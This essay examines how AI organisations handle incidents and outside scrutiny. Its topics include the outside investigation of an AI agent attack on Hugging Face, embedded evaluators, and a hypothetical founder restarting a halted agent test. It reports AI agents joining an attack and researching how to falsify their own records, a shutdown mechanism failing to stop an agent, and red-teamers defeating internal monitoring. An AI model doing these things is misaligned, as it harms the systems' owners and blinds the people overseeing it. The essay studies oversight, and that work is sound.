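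A small organisation can also publish its own incidents. METR, a non-profit, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outsiders can't verify that, and METR published the account months after the first incident.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, write a review after any failure that crosses a threshold set beforehand. The review covers the failure's effects and causes, and who will fix what. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, so engineers can describe their own mistakes. The threshold matters as much as this assumption, because it prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that a failure was too embarrassing to write up. But the assumption of good intentions may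 be false when a leader knowingly overrides a safeguard. A blameless review would then describe the leader's order as a gap in the process, so the leader's conduct needs a separate inquiry.

A publication date fixed in advance works like Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but it doesn't ensure that the report is good. Anthropic published reports on the risks of its models in February and August 2026 and invited outside reviews. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a survey whose sample size and framing made its results weak evidence about the level of risk. The reviewer's freedom to publish these findings helped readers more than the report's punctuality did.

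A report's quality also depends on what its writers are asked to do. Redwood Research argues that researchers who have to make the case that a model is safe will slip into advocacy. It would rather have them collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff.

Written reasons for exceptions tend to become stock phrases such as "commercially sensitive". A leader can also leave an exception off the list. Numbering the entries in sequence and giving an outsider a copy makes later deletions visible, but doesn't reveal exceptions that nobody wrote down.

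Since 2017, British regulators that take whistleblowers' reports have had to publish how many they received each year and how many they decided to act on. An organisation can change such totals by changing what qualifies as a report, and few readers would notice. To make its counts easier to check, it can borrow a method from bookkeeping. If it starts the quarter with three open cases, receives five and closes four, it must end with four open. If the next report starts with two, readers can ask what happened to the other two. The organisation should also publish how many cases it upheld and how many it is withholding details about.

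### Taking the leader out of the decision

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. By September he had left, and it had become an independent committee of the board. That was an improvement, but a leader who recuses himself may still decide which cases reach the committee, and the remaining members may owe him their positions.

A board with the legal power to dismiss a leader may be unable to enforce the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

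Naming an outside person or team to receive concerns gives staff someone to tell who doesn't work for the leader. In the effective altruism movement, anyone can bring a concern about a person or organisation to the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team. The team can advise, mediate or keep someone out of the centre's events, but it can't demand another organisation's records. Because the movement is small, the team may also know both sides socially. A recipient from another field, on a fixed term that the leader can't cut short, avoids that problem but still can't demand records.

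Organisations can easily drop non-disparagement terms, as OpenAI did in 2024 after the press found out about them. Publishing the standard exit agreement makes it harder to bring them back quietly. Former employees may still keep quiet if they need a reference in a field with only a handful of employers and funders.

### The Nonlinear dispute

In September 2023 Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, a long online post about how Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, had treated two former workers. No regulator supervised how Nonlinear handled such complaints, so Pace had investigated them himself over several months. Nonlinear published a longer reply that December. The procedure in this dispute is worth studying whichever side was right about the facts.

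Pace gave the two workers pseudonyms, which protected them from strangers, such as a future employer searching for their names. But Nonlinear was so small that its founders knew at once who the workers were. Anyone who promises people anonymity in a group that size should say who it will hide them from.

Before publication, Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence, and Pace declined. A delay can give an organisation time to pressure the people who complained, but it can also let an investigator correct mistakes before thousands of people read them. I think the extra week was worth allowing after such a long investigation, since readers then waited about three months for a full answer. A better procedure would have set a deadline for the reply at the start, perhaps ten days after Nonlinear received the written allegations, with an agreement that nobody would contact the complainants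 in the meantime.

Pace also had too many roles. He gathered the evidence, decided what was credible and chose when to publish, and his employer, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran the forum where the post appeared. He stepped in because nobody else was doing the job, so this is more a criticism of the community than of him. Even without a regulator, the community could have asked a second person, acceptable to both sides, to decide when to publish and check the draft against the evidence.

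### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An organisation without a supervisor can invite one for a limited purpose. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sets out the terms in unusual detail.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, its plans for repairs and whether the attack was part of a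 wider pattern.

The three first spent two days at OpenAI, working from about 285 records of agents' activity that the company had selected. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them a broader set of 1,196 records. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided whether to offer the extra visits, which changed the report substantially.

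The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed off after the attack, or search the company's systems directly. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

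OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The investigators marked paraphrases with brackets and stated at the top that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a good example of a written exception, because readers know where something is missing and have an outsider's opinion on whether it matters.

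Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, including the serious findings that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that many had researched ways to falsify their own records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was similarly cautious and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, companies could have pulled out of that exercise without anyone announcing it. A company that leaves this way creates a deep secret, because outsiders don't know that it withdrew.

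The attack report provides strong evidence about the agents but very little about the people in charge of them. Nobody asked the investigators to find out which managers had received warnings or why the tests resumed. An organisation that invites outsiders in to restore trust in its leaders has to include the leaders' decisions in the investigation.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would be present before anything went wrong, so they wouldn't need an invitation after each incident.

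Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Such an evaluator may be honest, but a harsh report could lose it that other business as well as its fee.

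In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval before it publishes. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could say, so the terms may have improved partly because the negotiations became public.

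OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations, each with a narrower task.

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models work against their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
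- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

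These assessments may well find important faults. In October staff from METR and Redwood Research finished a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But the terms fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi observes that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI is unlikely to approve an interview with an employee who has a concern about an executive.

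Anthropic's terms with METR look considerably better on paper, because they cover the company's practices and limit what it can cut. In both companies, though, the leaders chose the evaluators and could decline to renew their contracts. For reviews of risk reports, Redwood Research suggests letting any group apply and having the company select among applicants by published criteria, such as a large deposit or appointment by a government. Reviewers might also agree to take no money from AI companies for five years. This arrangement would suit a large developer better than a small charity, which could instead ask its main funder to choose the reviewer.

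### Whether the organisation is able to stop

Outsiders can report that a test should have been stopped, but someone inside the organisation has to stop it. Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone, made this argument in 2023 about a popular plan for safe AI development, in which developers use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe and check at each step whether the next system is safe to run. Much of the debate concerned whether this could work technically. Arnold pointed out that the plan also needs an organisation willing to pause indefinitely if a check fails, and he thought few had the culture for it.

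Arnold's reasons are mostly mundane. Careful work is slow and annoying, so people who don't believe in the danger find ways round the rules, especially if some rules are obviously for show. Managers avoid talking about a pause because staff will wonder about their jobs. Researchers who disagree with a pause can carry on at a competitor. Arnold concluded that leaders must make this culture one of their top three priorities, because the seventh never gets done. He cited an American hospital group that reported far fewer serious errors after about eight years of effort, which is longer than some AI developers expect to have. He also said his own employer was not a highly reliable organisation, which he thought reasonable for its current work but not for building powerful AI.

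One objection is that organisations build such cultures only when regulators force them to, as nuclear plants and airlines seem to show. If so, voluntary norms achieve little. But regulation isn't sufficient, because people in heavily regulated laboratories also put off replacing a filter when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Arnold's argument suggests that an organisation with no regulator should practise halting work. If staff regularly do so over small doubts and suffer nothing for it, a halt over a serious doubt will seem less extraordinary.

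David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 after more than three years and criticised its culture in *The Atlantic*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his essay. He argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear, which guarantees failures, and cited the Hugging Face attack and a shutdown mechanism that failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to bring in experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. He also wrote that he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

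OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* had already defended the approach he attacks, which the company calls iterative deployment, on the grounds that releasing systems step by step lets it learn from each one and gives society time to adapt. This is a fair answer for faults that show up in small, recoverable ways, but a poor one when the company fails to learn from a warning its staff have already seen, as happened before the Hugging Face attack.

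### A founder overrides a safety stop

Suppose an AI non-profit with 40 staff tests software agents. Its founder appoints three of the five directors, so a complaint to the board is in effect a complaint to him. At 21:40 on a Monday, a test stops automatically because an agent has tried to log in to a university's server. At 22:05 someone using the founder's account restarts the test. The founder wants results before a funder visits on Wednesday. An engineer notices the restart at nine on Tuesday.

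The organisation set up some safeguards in a calmer year, when the founder had nothing to lose by agreeing to them. All staff can read the incident log. A retired air-accident investigator receives concerns and holds a copy of the log. Any two directors can open an inquiry into a third, and changing that rule requires 30 days' notice to staff. The main grant agreement requires the organisation to tell the funder if it dismisses the investigator or publishes its quarterly report more than two weeks late.

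#### The first day

The engineer and a colleague stop the test and cut off its network access. She enters the times, the account and the server in the log. She writes "the founder's account" rather than "the founder" because she doesn't yet know who was using it. She leaves out any guess about motive. She sends the entry to the investigator immediately instead of waiting for the nightly copy.

Someone calls the university that afternoon with the times of the attempts so that it can check its own records. The founder gets the same log entry as everyone else and is asked for a written account. He could still order the engineer to delete the entry, but the investigator already has it, so he would be caught in a concealment he couldn't defend, even though he might have been able to defend his original decision.

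#### The first week

The two directors whom the founder didn't appoint open an inquiry and ask the investigator to run it. The founder takes no part in it and has no say over the engineer's job while it lasts. On Friday all staff receive a notice of what happened, what the university knows and when to expect the inquiry's report.

In a blameless review of how one account could restart a halted test, a junior engineer who once showed the founder the command can say so without fear. The inquiry deals with the founder's own conduct. His argument is that he thought there was a 90% chance that this alarm was false, because 27 of the stop's last 30 alarms had been.

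His estimate was reasonable, but the decision also depended on the stakes. Waiting for a colleague in the morning would have delayed him by about 11 hours. With a 10% chance that the alarm was real, waiting was the better choice if an intrusion into the university would be more than ten times as bad as that delay, which it plainly would be. He also acted alone and didn't write down his reasons. The inquiry can criticise him for both without deciding that he is reckless by nature. It should also recommend fixing the alarm, because staff will learn to ignore one that is wrong nine times out of ten.

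#### The first quarter

The quarterly report comes out on its usual date, with the number of stops and overrides and the total number of concerns at the start and end of the quarter. It also discloses that the founder restarted a halted test. Restarting a test now takes two people. The report withholds the engineer's name and the technical weakness that the agent was probing, and states that the weakness will be disclosed once the university has repaired it.

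The investigator will compare the engineer's next pay review with those of her colleagues. He also recommends that the founder give up the right to appoint one of his three directors. If the founder refuses, the recommendation and the refusal appear side by side in the report, so staff and funders can draw their own conclusions.

He could also decide in the second week to dismiss the investigator and close the log. All 40 staff would see the log disappear, and the grant agreement would require him to tell the funder, which could hold back its next payment. If he has enough other funding, he may accept that. The investigator would still have a dated copy of the log, and the university would still know when to look.
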